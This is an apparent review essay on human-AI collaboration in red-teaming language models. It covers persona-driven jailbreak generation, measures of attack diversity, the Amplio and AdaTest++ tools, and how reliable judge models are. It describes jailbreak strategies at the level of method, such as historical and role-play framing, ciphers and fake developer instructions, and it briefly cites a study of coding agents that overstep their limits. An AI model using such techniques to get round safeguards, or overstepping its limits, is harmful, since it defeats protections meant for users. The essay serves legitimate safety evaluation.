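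The historical revisionist persona may owe much of its success to often setting requests in an earlier era. Historical scenarios were already one of *RainbowPlus*'s attack styles. The stay-at-home mother's successful prompts also relied on history. Of the ten terms that best distinguished them from her failed prompts, two were "homemade" and "mom discreetly", but six concerned history, including "1920s" and "prohibition era".

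Deng and colleagues suggest that motives and goals make attacks succeed, while demographic details and everyday circumstances make them varied. The averages broadly fit this idea, but the expert and everyday personas differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it. A better test would give the stay-at-home mother a strong motive and leave the rest of her description unchanged.

Personas also worked better alongside the fixed categories than on their own. Without *RainbowPlus*, generated expert personas had an average success rate of 0.190 and a diversity score of 0.510. On Qwen2.5-72B, generated everyday-user personas produced near-copies of the seed prompts, with a diversity score of 0.10. Their success rate on that model was still 0.21, twice the baseline, because repeating a prompt that works raises the success rate.

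#### GPT-4o as writer and judge

GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, scored the personas and judged the responses, and in one of the six tests it was also the target. Using a single judge makes the methods easier to compare, but the judge's mistakes may favour some personas over others. For example, if GPT-4o tends to label accounts of historical crimes as unsafe, the historical revisionist will seem more effective than it is. Deng and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that judge models may be poor at subjective questions, such as bias against marginalised groups, and suggested adding human ratings.

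All six targets are old by late 2026. The success rates are useful for comparing the methods under the same conditions, but they don't show how often current models would fail.

### Writing as yourself or as someone else

In the Playground study, people wrote the personas. Ten of the 11 participants wrote about themselves at least once, and all ten included hobbies such as cooking, hiking or video games. Several added where they grew up, their profession or their cultural community. P10 said personal details made a persona "feel more credible and easier to reason about".

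Third-person personas focused more on skills. P05, for example, invented a multilingual spy, and P07 and P08 invented characters who knew how to manipulate people. Participants' descriptions of themselves resembled the everyday users in the automated tests, while their invented characters resembled the experts. If those tests are a guide, people who write only about themselves will get more varied prompts but fewer successful attacks. Nobody has tested the personas participants wrote in this way.

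People who wrote in the first person were also more reluctant to push towards harmful content. P03 said that writing "I" felt too close, while the third person felt "more like an experiment". P06, the only participant who never wrote a first-person persona, preferred a fictional character. Deng and colleagues call this sense of separation between the writer and the harmful request *psychological distance*.

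Grammatical person may not be the whole explanation. A spy or a manipulator gives the writer more reason to ask for something harmful than a software developer who likes rock climbing. Researchers could separate these effects by asking people to write the same character as "I" and as "she". The tool can also make more extreme requests than a first-person writer would, as when P10's product designer persona asked for a speech belittling disabled people.

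In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) recommend creating this distance deliberately, as actors do when they use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance. One exercise is to think of the character as another person, and they suggest that red-teamers do this with the malicious users they imitate. Red-teamers could also use a separate username or computer profile for this work. The suggestions are plausible, but Pendse and colleagues base them on other professions and didn't try them with red-teamers.

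Distance can be a drawback, because a fictional attacker may have little in common with real users. Kim and colleagues' participants got some of their best material from painful personal experience, which is hard to use while keeping a distance. One participant hesitated to write prejudiced prompts because doing so conflicted with their values, and felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences as their own.

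### Why generated voices sound like outsiders

P06 observed that most of the Playground's rewritten prompts sounded like "outgroup" members describing a group rather than members speaking for themselves. Participants had written the personas, so the problem can arise even with human-written personas.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers an explanation based on how models learn. Online text rarely states its author's identity. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the text is often about blind people and may well be written by someone who can see. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws heavily on what others have written about blind people. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which makes members of a group sound more alike than they are.

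Wang and colleagues ran studies with 3,200 people and four models, covering 16 identities. They had the models answer as members of each group, then compared those answers with ones from actual members and from outsiders imitating them. On questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' than to the members' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to fully see crowds at the border.

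The pattern didn't hold for every group, and it disappeared when the task was to label or paraphrase text. The models also date from 2023. Using a name associated with a group instead of the group's label often brought the answers closer to real members' answers, but the researchers tested this only for Black and White men and women.

Stereotypes can also enter earlier, when a model writes the persona. Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, showed 54 laypeople ten personas written by experts in human-computer interaction and ten by GPT-4o. Participants found the AI's personas more informative and consistent, but also more stereotypical. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to AI companions with a stated race, built on three models. Differences in aggression varied by model, and some matched historical stereotypes.

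An unrealistic prompt can still expose a weakness. Participant P08 found some of the rewritten prompts helpful for jailbreaking, even though P08 wouldn't say them. Realism matters more when a team wants to know how a model will affect ordinary users. A clumsy imitation of a disabled user might get past a model's safeguards without showing how the model treats disabled people. In the earlier version of their study, Deng and colleagues state that their method isn't designed to realistically imitate how people with these backgrounds would attack.

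### Identity as a test condition

Another objection is that personas based on race, religion or wealth can turn people into caricatures, and that ranking personas by success can make some groups look more dangerous than others. Deng and colleagues reply that identity is "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model". In their view, the purpose is to check whether a model's safeguards work equally well for everyone, and a difference between personas is a fault in the model. They recommend reporting the personas that failed to draw out harmful output as well as those that succeeded.

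This is a good reason to include identity in a test, but their experiment isn't well suited to this. The program picks personas that seem likely to produce harmful prompts, then rewrites the request to suit them. If a political strategist succeeds where a yoga instructor fails, the cause could be the wording, the motive or the topic. To test for equal treatment, a researcher needs to change only the identity in the request, as Haq and Saldías did when they replaced "White" with "Black".

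Deng and colleagues also announce five guidelines for writing respectful personas but list only three. They advise red-teamers to involve people with relevant experience when the stakes are high, to check regularly which identities their personas include and how they portray them, and to describe a person's circumstances instead of supposed group traits. A persona might say, for instance, that someone works nights and cares for a parent. Such details should make the rewriting model less likely to produce a stereotype, although nobody has yet compared the two kinds of description.

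## Diversity: whether assistance widens the search

Generated personas raised the diversity score in tests by Deng and colleagues, but that score only measures how few words the prompts share. A red team usually cares more about whether it has tested for enough different harms and tried enough different tricks. AI help could widen the search by suggesting some that a person wouldn't have thought of, or narrow it if everyone on a team accepts the same suggestions.

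### Four kinds of diversity

Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four things, and a set of prompts can have plenty of one and little of another.

| Kind | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words and phrases | Word overlap, as in the diversity score |
| Topic | The harm that the prompt asks about | Number of risk categories |
| Attack strategy | The way the prompt tries to avoid a refusal | Number of attack styles |
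| Team coverage | What different people contribute | Topics and strategies the team covers together |

Suppose four prompts ask a chatbot to "play a villain who praises" fraud, bullying, smoking and gambling, respectively. The set covers four topics, but its diversity score is only about 0.17 because any two prompts share five of their six words. Four prompts that cover only one topic, praise of fraud, would score a perfect 1 if they shared no words.

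| Four invented prompts | Diversity score | Topics | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role-play template with four subjects | 0.17 | 4 | 1 |
| One role-play request in four wordings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One request as a role play, a poem, a cipher and a fake developer instruction | Depends on the wording | 1 | 4 |

A team's coverage depends on how much its members' work overlaps. If Ana and Ben both test the same four of six risk categories, their team covers four. If Cleo and Dan test only three each, with none in common, their team covers all six. A study that reports only averages per person would rank Ana and Ben higher.

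Diversity also depends on which topics and strategies are combined. Ten prompts could include every risk category and every attack style in *Rainbow Teaming*'s grid while filling only 10 of its 100 cells. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes the same problem in collections of prompt injection attacks. It classifies attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Together, the collections covered the individual properties broadly but left many combinations of the rarer ones untested, and adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't fill those gaps.

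To compare attacks by meaning rather than wording, researchers often use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that even a set of attacks with widely spaced embeddings may lack variety in risk category and attack style. Wang, Xue and colleagues therefore reward their attack models for covering combinations of the two. Coverage of these combinations is a more direct measure of what a red team cares about, but it depends on the list of categories. According to *AutoPI* (2026), earlier work on prompt injection provided no fixed, shared list of techniques for comparing attackers.

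Embeddings can still measure diversity much better than word counts. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, had three people sort batches of 20 imaginative scientific hypotheses into groups that each expressed one idea. The number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an embedding measure, but only 0.39 with a measure based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words. This comparison used only ten batches and no attacks, but it is a good reason not to treat varied wording as proof of varied ideas.

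Diversity of any kind is also distinct from success. In the *OpenRT* (2026) tests, some attack methods with little variety succeeded very often, while some more varied ones did poorly.

### Amplio: new prompts from old ones

*Exploring Empty Spaces*, by Catherine Yeh and colleagues, is the most direct study of a tool meant to help red-teamers diversify their prompts. The researchers first interviewed 12 practitioners at Apple who expand datasets for training or testing models. Seven said that understanding the data, especially its diversity, was a major challenge, and one asked how to know what was missing.

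They built a tool, Amplio, to answer this with a map. Each prompt is a dot, and prompts with similar embeddings usually appear close together, so a sparse or blank area may indicate a gap in the dataset. The user selects a dot and generates variants of that prompt in one of three ways.

**Adding concepts.** The user sets sliders for themes such as surveillance or fraud. Each theme has its own list of numbers, which Amplio adds to the prompt's embedding in proportion to the slider's setting, from −1 to 1:

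new embedding = old embedding + sum of (setting × theme)

One model turns the new embedding back into text, and another corrects the grammar. The themes come from a program that found 10,000 recurring patterns in 2.8 million prompts and pieces of conversation.

**Blending two prompts.** The user draws an arrow on the map from one prompt to another, and Amplio generates prompts that lie between them:

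new embedding = first + α × (second − first)

If the user asks for three new prompts, α takes the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The new prompt is close to the first prompt when α is low and moves toward the second as α increases.

In Amplio, the user tells a language model how to vary a prompt, for example by using slang or changing who the prompt is about. Amplio also suggests instructions that suit the chosen prompt.

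#### How the red-teamers used it

The study's 18 Apple red-teamers each worked with the same 1,000 prompts, sampled at random from a public Anthropic dataset. Their goal was to make the collection more diverse so that it would be better at exposing harmful behaviour. After exploring the map for about five minutes, they used each method for about eight minutes, in counterbalanced order, while thinking aloud. They then rated the results and answered interview questions.

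Seven participants began with sparse clusters, and four looked for dots far from the others. Another four began with the most controversial or interesting categories, and three with very short or very long prompts. The map influenced where many of them started in a way that a plain list of prompts could not have. But it reduces 768-dimensional embeddings to two dimensions, so some of the gaps on the screen may not be real. Even a real gap shows only that the dataset has few prompts of that kind, and the target model may have no weakness there.

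Participants produced 1,218 new prompts in 219 rounds (a round is one press of the button that generates prompts). That is about 68 prompts per person in 24 minutes. Each person deleted only about three on average.

| Method | Rounds per person | New prompts per person | Participants' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 4.8 | 26.6 | Most useful for 14 of 18 |
| Blending two prompts | 3.3 | 19.1 | Second most useful for 14 |
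| Adding concepts | 4.1 | 21.9 | Least useful for 10 |

The differences in output were not statistically significant. They also partly reflect how many prompts people chose to generate at once, so the rankings are more informative.

Participants liked the language model because it was easy to use and its results were relevant. Four said their familiarity with such models may have influenced their ranking. The other methods produced stranger results. One participant took a question about spying on a girlfriend, added concepts related to surveillance, fraud and manipulation, and got a question about watching people's "phones and knees". Another tried to blend a request for stolen credit card numbers with a question about Donald Trump, but Amplio just put the two side by side.

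The most useful method did not necessarily widen the search most. One participant found the language model's sentences repetitive, and another said that concepts and blending encouraged more creative thinking. Four thought that adding concepts varied the topics effectively. Blending also offered a more direct way than the language model to vary the degree of hostility. One red-teamer blended hostile and admiring statements about a politician to get intermediate degrees, which could help locate the point where a model's behaviour changes.

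The assisting model refused requests from six participants. This is a problem for diversity because refusals are unlikely to fall evenly across topics. If the model helps with rude jokes but not with weapons, more of the new prompts will be about rude jokes than weapons, even if the red-teamer wanted both.

Participants also relied heavily on Amplio's suggestions. All 18 used at least one suggested instruction for the language model, and only eight wrote their own. Fifteen stayed within the suggested lists when adding concepts, and 16 chose only suggested prompts when blending. The suggestions depended on the starting prompt, so people who started from different prompts saw different suggestions. But a team whose members all started with the same obvious gap could easily end up with similar prompts.

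#### What the study leaves open

Yeh and colleagues coloured the new dots by participant and observed that each person generally filled different spaces on the map. This is the study's only evidence on team coverage. The researchers didn't measure the overlap between participants or compare it with that between people working unaided, so the tool may have made participants' prompts more or less alike.

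The number of starting prompts doesn't settle this either. The paper reports 126 unique starting prompts and an average of seven per person. Since 18 participants times seven is exactly 126, either no two people chose the same prompt or the researchers added up the individual counts. The second explanation is more likely, because if everyone had picked seven of the original prompts at random, there would have been about seven or eight matches between participants.

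Because nobody worked without AI, the study can't show that Amplio widened anyone's search. The diversity ratings came from the participants, soon after the researchers had told them that diversity was the goal. Nobody tested the prompts on a target model, so nobody knows how many would have worked. One participant asked for a way to try prompts on the model they wanted to test. The study does show that experienced red-teamers could generate many variants quickly, and that most preferred giving instructions in words to moving sliders.

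### AdaTest++: exploring widely or pursuing a failure

A red-teamer who finds a failure has to decide whether to investigate it further or look elsewhere. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues studied this decision in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, their 2023 paper on AdaTest++. Participants tested GPT-3 and a Microsoft program that labels the sentiment of a text, both now mainly of historical interest. They had to avoid malicious questions when testing GPT-3, so the study is more about finding failures in general than about deliberate attack.

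The researchers first watched six experts on algorithmic harm, each with more than seven years of research experience, test a sentiment program. The experts drew on what they already knew, such as common stereotypes or language models' trouble with negation. They also formed hypotheses from the program's failures. One expert found that the program labelled a sentence about a friend's wedding as positive, although the speaker hadn't received an invitation. The expert guessed that a cheerful first half could cause this error, then tested similar sentences.

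Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five editable instructions for the assisting model:

| Instruction to the assistant | Likely use |
|---|---|
| List different types of tests in an area | Finding new topics |
| Write a test in a given style about a given subject | Starting on a topic |
| Write a test that uses a given phrase, with an example to follow | Narrowing a topic |
| Fill in the blanks in a sentence | Checking a hypothesis |
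| Write more tests like the selected ones | Pursuing a failure |

The tool also showed a tree of folders, with the number of passed and failed tests in each, so that users could see which areas they had explored.

Six practitioners then used AdaTest++, three on each target model. Those testing the sentiment program received 13 folders for kinds of identity, such as religion and age. One explored religion in depth, creating a folder for Catholicism with a subfolder for female priests. Others briefly tried one identity after another.

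The three people testing GPT-3 had to come up with their own topics. One stayed mainly with travel questions, while the others opened a new folder whenever they found a new kind of failure. Sometimes one search led to another. When GPT-3 repeated a question as its answer, one participant who had been looking for something else made a folder to collect more examples. This group more often formed hypotheses from surprising results, while people testing the sentiment program more often started with a hypothesis and asked for tests of it, perhaps because the supplied folders had already suggested what to look for.

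The two participants who created the most topics relied heavily on the assistant's suggestions. This fits the idea that AI help can widen a search, but with only six participants, the evidence is little more than anecdotal. Curiosity may also have led these two to explore more topics and click on more suggestions.

The study also provides a little evidence on team coverage. Participants created 27 topics in total (the paper's summary says 26), and only two overlapped. That is encouraging, but participants worked on two quite different tasks, so some had little opportunity to overlap. The count also depends on how people named and divided their folders. As in the Amplio study, nobody tested the models without AI help, so the study cannot show whether people would have overlapped more without it.

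### Do suggestions make people's ideas more alike?

If a tool gives every red-teamer the same ideas, each person could have more ideas while the team as a whole has fewer. No published study appears to have measured whether AI suggestions make different red-teamers' attacks more alike. The best available evidence comes from creative tasks, where several experiments have found this effect.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes one of the most extreme results. People who used ChatGPT for tasks such as designing a toy produced ideas that others rated more creative, but only 6% of the AI-aided toy ideas were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working alone. The review also covers a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis, which found that they improved individually but converged on similar opening moves. The chess result may be closer to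 red-teaming, because players, like attackers, want moves that work.

#### Whose idea it is

The effect seems to depend on what the AI contributes. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some worked alone, some received a suggested metaphor and explanation from an AI model, and some wrote their own metaphor and let the AI help only with the explanation.

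The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI helps with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became significantly more alike when the AI supplied them, but not when it only helped to explain them. When the comparison included the explanations, however, the texts of people who had help explaining were also more alike than those of people working alone, because they expressed their varied ideas in more similar ways. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when everyone received AI ideas.

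Nguyen and colleagues found less harm from AI ideas in a much larger experiment, in which 450 people wrote hypotheses and 1,800 wrote short stories. Variety fell when the AI wrote a first draft or the final version. When the AI only offered ideas and the person wrote the text, variety was slightly higher than without AI for the hypotheses and slightly lower for the stories.

A smaller follow-up used the human sorting described earlier. The table shows the average number of different ideas people found in each batch of 20 hypotheses.

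| Who wrote the hypotheses | Different ideas per 20 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One AI model alone | 1.8 |
| Several AI models with personas | 7.2 |
| People with ideas from one AI model | 7.7 |
| People with ideas from several AI models with personas | 8.5 |

The two experiments seem to conflict, since AI ideas made metaphors more alike but barely affected hypotheses. The difference is most likely due to how much of the answer each assistant supplied. Nguyen and colleagues' assistant offered phrases of three to five words, which a person still had to turn into a hypothesis. Dong and Yakura's assistant offered a metaphor and an explanation, which was nearly the whole answer. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

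Complete AI-written prompts may be more likely than short hints to reduce a red team's variety. All three of Amplio's methods produce complete prompts. The PersonaTeaming Playground offers both, and users who took only a general idea from a hint had plenty of room to differ.

#### Varied assistants and mixed teams

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI assistant different personas increased the variety of hypotheses most when people contributed least. For hypotheses that came straight from one AI model, personas increased variety by an amount equal to 24% of the variety among people working alone. The increase was only 0.4% when people wrote the hypotheses themselves from AI ideas, because they were already supplying the variety that the personas were meant to add.

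Personas are also a poor replacement for a varied team. Dong and Yakura gave three AI models personas based on their participants' real backgrounds, including age, education and first language. Every set of metaphors the models wrote was less varied than every set from people, including people who had received AI ideas. The best model's metaphors were about 75% as varied as those from people working alone.

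Another possibility is to give the assistant to only part of the team. Nguyen and colleagues measure a group's variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If a share *x* of the group uses AI, the two answers may come from two people working alone, two people with AI, or one of each:

variety = (1 − *x*)² × *U* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

*U* is the average difference between two unaided answers, *A* between two AI-aided answers, and *M* between an unaided answer and an AI-aided one.

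In a hypothetical example, *U* is 0.6, *A* is 0.4 and *M* is 0.7. The ideas of AI-aided people are similar to each other but quite unlike everyone else's.

| Share of the team using AI | Variety |
|---|---|
| None | 0.600 |
| A quarter | 0.625 |
| Half | 0.600 |
| Everyone | 0.400 |

A tool that reduces variety when everyone uses it can therefore increase variety when only some people do. Several of the curves Nguyen and colleagues measured also peaked at partial use. A red team can't assume the same of attack prompts, and an average difference doesn't show whether anyone has tested a particular harm. But the calculation shows why a red team that compares only full assistance with none may miss the best arrangement.

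#### The nearest evidence from testing AI systems

Two studies from 2026 come closer to red-teaming, and both found that AI help broadened what people considered. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries brainstorm risks in 11 teams. Some teams started with a list of risks from AI practitioners, and others with a list from a network of AI models playing people the technology might affect, such as users and regulators. Teams with the AI list named more risks overall, including more risks to society as a whole and more that arise from how people interact with AI. Because every team started with a list, the study shows that the AI list was a better starting point than the practitioners' list but doesn't show whether it was better than no list.

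*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) did include an unaided condition. Sixteen university students wrote instructions for an AI content moderator and built sets of comments to test it. Each student did this once with AI-generated test cases and other AI help, and once without, in counterbalanced order. Their test sets covered an average of 58% of 24 categories, such as the target of a comment and how harsh it was, with AI and 49% without it.

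This is probably the best evidence that assistance can widen one person's search for an AI system's failures. But the AI-assisted test sets were 79% larger, with about 14 comments instead of 8, and a larger set usually covers more categories whether or not AI helped write it. The researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the difference. One participant also complained that the examples the AI generated together were too similar. Lee and Kahng measured each person's coverage separately, so two students could both have reached 58% by covering exactly the same categories.

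Red-teaming may also push people towards similar ideas more strongly than these tasks do, because the target model's response shows at once whether an attack has worked. Such feedback can make an automated attacker's prompts more alike. In one training run described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between them had fallen to 64% of its original value after 24 updates. People get bored and like to try new things, so they may resist this better than a program. But a red-teamer whose employer counts successful attacks has good reason to keep using a suggestion that works, and so does every colleague who receives the same one.

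## Judging harm: where people and automated judges part

Deciding whether an attack worked means deciding whether the response was harmful, which can involve three separate judgements. *Compliance* is whether the model did what the attacker asked. *Accuracy* is whether the answer is correct enough to help someone do harm. *Harm in context* depends on who receives the answer, where they live and what they are likely to do with it.

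| Invented response | Complied? | Accurate enough to do harm? | Harmful in context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story with made-up bomb instructions | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A strict diet plan for a healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The same plan for someone with an eating disorder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy matters for instructions but hardly at all for a slur, which can hurt people whether or not it is accurate. If a success rate counts only compliance, all three rows would count as equally successful attacks.

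### When a jailbroken model gives a wrong answer

Testing the accuracy of dangerous instructions is difficult, because few people know whether a bomb design would work and building one to check would be unsafe. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For example, they told some models to refuse maths problems and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded ordinary sums as questions about counting bombs, which triggered the model's existing safeguards. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct.

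Their measure, the *jailbreak tax*, is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when a jailbreak works:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%. Of the eight jailbreaks the researchers tested, some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while one reduced its accuracy in maths by as much as 92%. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore produce answers of very different quality.

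Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on five sets of mostly biological questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking effort. Compliance is therefore a better sign of accuracy than it was for older models. But the questions were multiple-choice, and models lost more accuracy on those that needed more reasoning, so a jailbroken model might still make mistakes in a long practical procedure.

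### Hard cases for dataset builders

The 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had trouble with all three judgements. Even compliance could be unclear, because some responses contained both harmful and acceptable passages, and others began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Some prompts worked on one model and failed on another, or worked once and never again, so interviewees weren't sure whether to call them adversarial.

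One interviewee said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a dangerous request with fiction or mistakes. The interviewees had to decide whether engaging with the request was enough to count as harmful, or whether the answer also had to be usable. Another interviewee pointed out that it takes a professional to tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

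Other cases depended on law and culture. Two interviewees couldn't decide whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had violated copyright. A researcher working abroad struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law there differed from the law at home.

Language can also change a model's answer and how people react to it. One interviewee gave the example of a user who asks whether long-term phone use will affect their eyesight. In English, the model said phone use would inevitably ruin the user's eyes and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another interviewee said that a translation can be correct and still sound strange. English speakers often begin an answer with "that's a good question", but this is unusual in Korean.

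The interviewees rarely asked who would be at risk. They mostly judged responses for a general user, without considering children or older people separately. Specialists could have helped, but the few interviewees who had worked with people outside computer science had done so only on other projects, such as drug discovery with biologists and AI agents with cognitive scientists.

### Why practitioners use judge models anyway

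People can't read everything a large exercise produces. One interviewee had helped run a competition with more than 2 million chats. At 30 seconds per chat, reading them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Another interviewee said human evaluators were hard to recruit even for the final stage of a project.

Practitioners set up their automated judges in different ways. One practitioner read a model's responses, looked for patterns and turned them into instructions for a stronger model. Another combined three judges: a program that searched for harmful words, the published judge StrongREJECT, and one of his own. He hoped the judges would make up for each other's mistakes because they used different criteria.

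The same practitioner complained that a judge model could give different scores to the same prompt. He thought outright errors were rare, but changing scores are a problem for anyone who needs a fixed threshold. If a response scores 0.48 on one run and 0.52 on the next, a threshold of 0.5 counts the same attack as a failure and then as a success. Another interviewee worried about the cost of good judge models and wanted researchers to test them on the task before relying on them. A third said that OpenAI had banned their lab from using its models because their red-teaming research involved harmful content, which violated its terms of use.

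Most interviewees trusted people more than judge models, but only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation or inspection. They had few rules for choosing evaluators. One hired anonymous online workers to check a classifier's results and acknowledged that such workers might rush to earn money. Another described his evaluators as well-educated people with good English. That background helps them read a response but doesn't qualify them to assess instructions for making poison gas.

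### What the RedTWIZ figures measure

In an Amazon competition, five university teams built attack programs and five built protected coding assistants. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the attack programs, which had 200 conversations with each assistant in the second tournament. The paper reports that an automated tool credited most of the program's successes and human annotators only a small fraction, which seems at first to show a large disagreement between people and software.

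The scoring rules largely explain the difference. According to the organisers' paper, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the tool first checked each conversation for Python code with security flaws, and the attack counted as a success if it found any. Only the remaining conversations went to the human annotators, who were cybersecurity experts. Three of them labelled each conversation, and the majority label was used.

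The table follows the conversations through both stages. The counts are calculated from Horal and colleagues' percentages for each type of attack.

| Assistant | Successes credited by the tool | Conversations left for annotators | Successes credited by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 175 | 20 (11%) |
| 3 | 85 | 115 | 10 (9%) |
| 4 | 92 | 108 | 39 (36%) |
| 5 | 25 | 175 | 6 (3%) |
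| Total | 287 | 713 | 75 (11%) |

The paper's text gives 85 human-validated successes instead of 75. It also gives the tool's overall rate for the fifth assistant as 15.5%, but that seems to be the combined rate for the tool and the annotators. The tool's total of 287 matches the 28.7% that the paper reports elsewhere.

The annotators never saw the tool's 287 successes, so they couldn't have rejected any of them. They were also answering a different question, which was whether the assistant had complied with a malicious request. If a user innocently asks for a login page and gets insecure code, the tool counts a success, but an annotator would find no malicious request. An annotator might count a well-written program for stealing passwords as compliance when the tool would not count it as a success. The figures therefore can't show that the human evaluation was "stricter", as Horal and colleagues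 call it.

The tool's judgments may match people's well when both address the same question. *RedCoder* (2025) reports a check in which a PhD student reviewed 20 conversations for insecure code, and the student's judgments matched the tool's on 18. The check used only one reviewer and a small sample, but it suggests that the tournament's rules caused much of the apparent disagreement.

The annotators weren't exactly judging harm either. Checking every piece of code for malicious functions is slow and error-prone, so the organisers told them to concentrate on the attacker's intent. An attack counted as successful if the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, even harmless code, so the human labels mostly measure compliance.

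#### How the judge changes the success rate

Horal and colleagues also tested judge models on conversations that people had labelled. One test used equal numbers of conversations with and without a malicious explanation, so a perfect judge would give a success rate of 50%. The table shows the success rates that three models would give, calculated from their published error rates.

| Judge model | Malicious conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | Success rate reported |
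|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77% | 37% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 12% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 4% | 16% |

The attacks are the same in each row, yet the highest success rate is more than three times the lowest. Comparing two attack methods is therefore of little use if different judges scored them.

False alarms matter even more when real successes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed and Llama makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would flag about 33 of the 50 successes and 116 of the 950 failures. The reported success rate would be about 15% instead of 5%, and more than three-quarters of the flagged responses would be false alarms. A team testing a well-protected model therefore needs to check the flagged responses by hand, and some of the unflagged ones to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

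### How closely judge models agree with people

Raw agreement rates can be misleading. In *AdversaBench* (2026), which tested models on tasks such as reasoning and following instructions, two judge models agreed on 87% of cases. But one labelled about 97% of cases as failures and the other about 90%, so they would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance.

Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

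kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These two judges had a kappa of −0.05. Kappa can understate agreement when one label is rare, because a few disagreements can bring it close to zero even if the judges agree on nearly everything. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, found that Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.85 for one type of violation to slightly below zero for others. The researchers attribute the low values partly to the rarity of those violations. Many of the real disagreements involved very long records of an agent's work, which judge models seemed to have trouble following.

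Results also depend on how researchers choose the test cases. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had three people label 100 responses as harmful or not, and they agreed almost perfectly, so few of the cases can have been hard. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) deliberately looked for borderline cases by taking prompts on which its judge model had given different verdicts to two similar target models. The researchers then labelled the responses themselves.

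*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, allows a direct comparison with human disagreement because some of the six people who checked responses against written rules checked the same ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judge models with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis.

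| Material | Kappa, judge model and people | Kappa, people with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mostly clear-cut responses | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.97 |
| 80 responses that might be unsafe, chosen to be hard | 0.82 | Not given |
| 104 possible refusals of harmless requests, chosen to be hard | 0.58 | Not given |
| 90 responses checked against written rules | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Replies to users showing psychosis | 0.56 to 0.75 | Not given |

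The researchers agreed with the judge on 79% of the refusal cases, compared with 91% of the possibly unsafe ones. The lower figure is surprising, because refusals sound like the easiest thing to judge. Partial answers may be one reason for the disagreement, as they were for Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees.

The psychosis study also tested whether several judges are better than one, a question raised by the practitioner who hoped his three judges would correct each other. A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below the best single model's 0.75. Combining the models did protect the researchers from choosing the worst one.

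### Microsoft's case for human judgement

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team uses automated tools heavily, including judge models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people should remain involved because red-teaming requires subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence.

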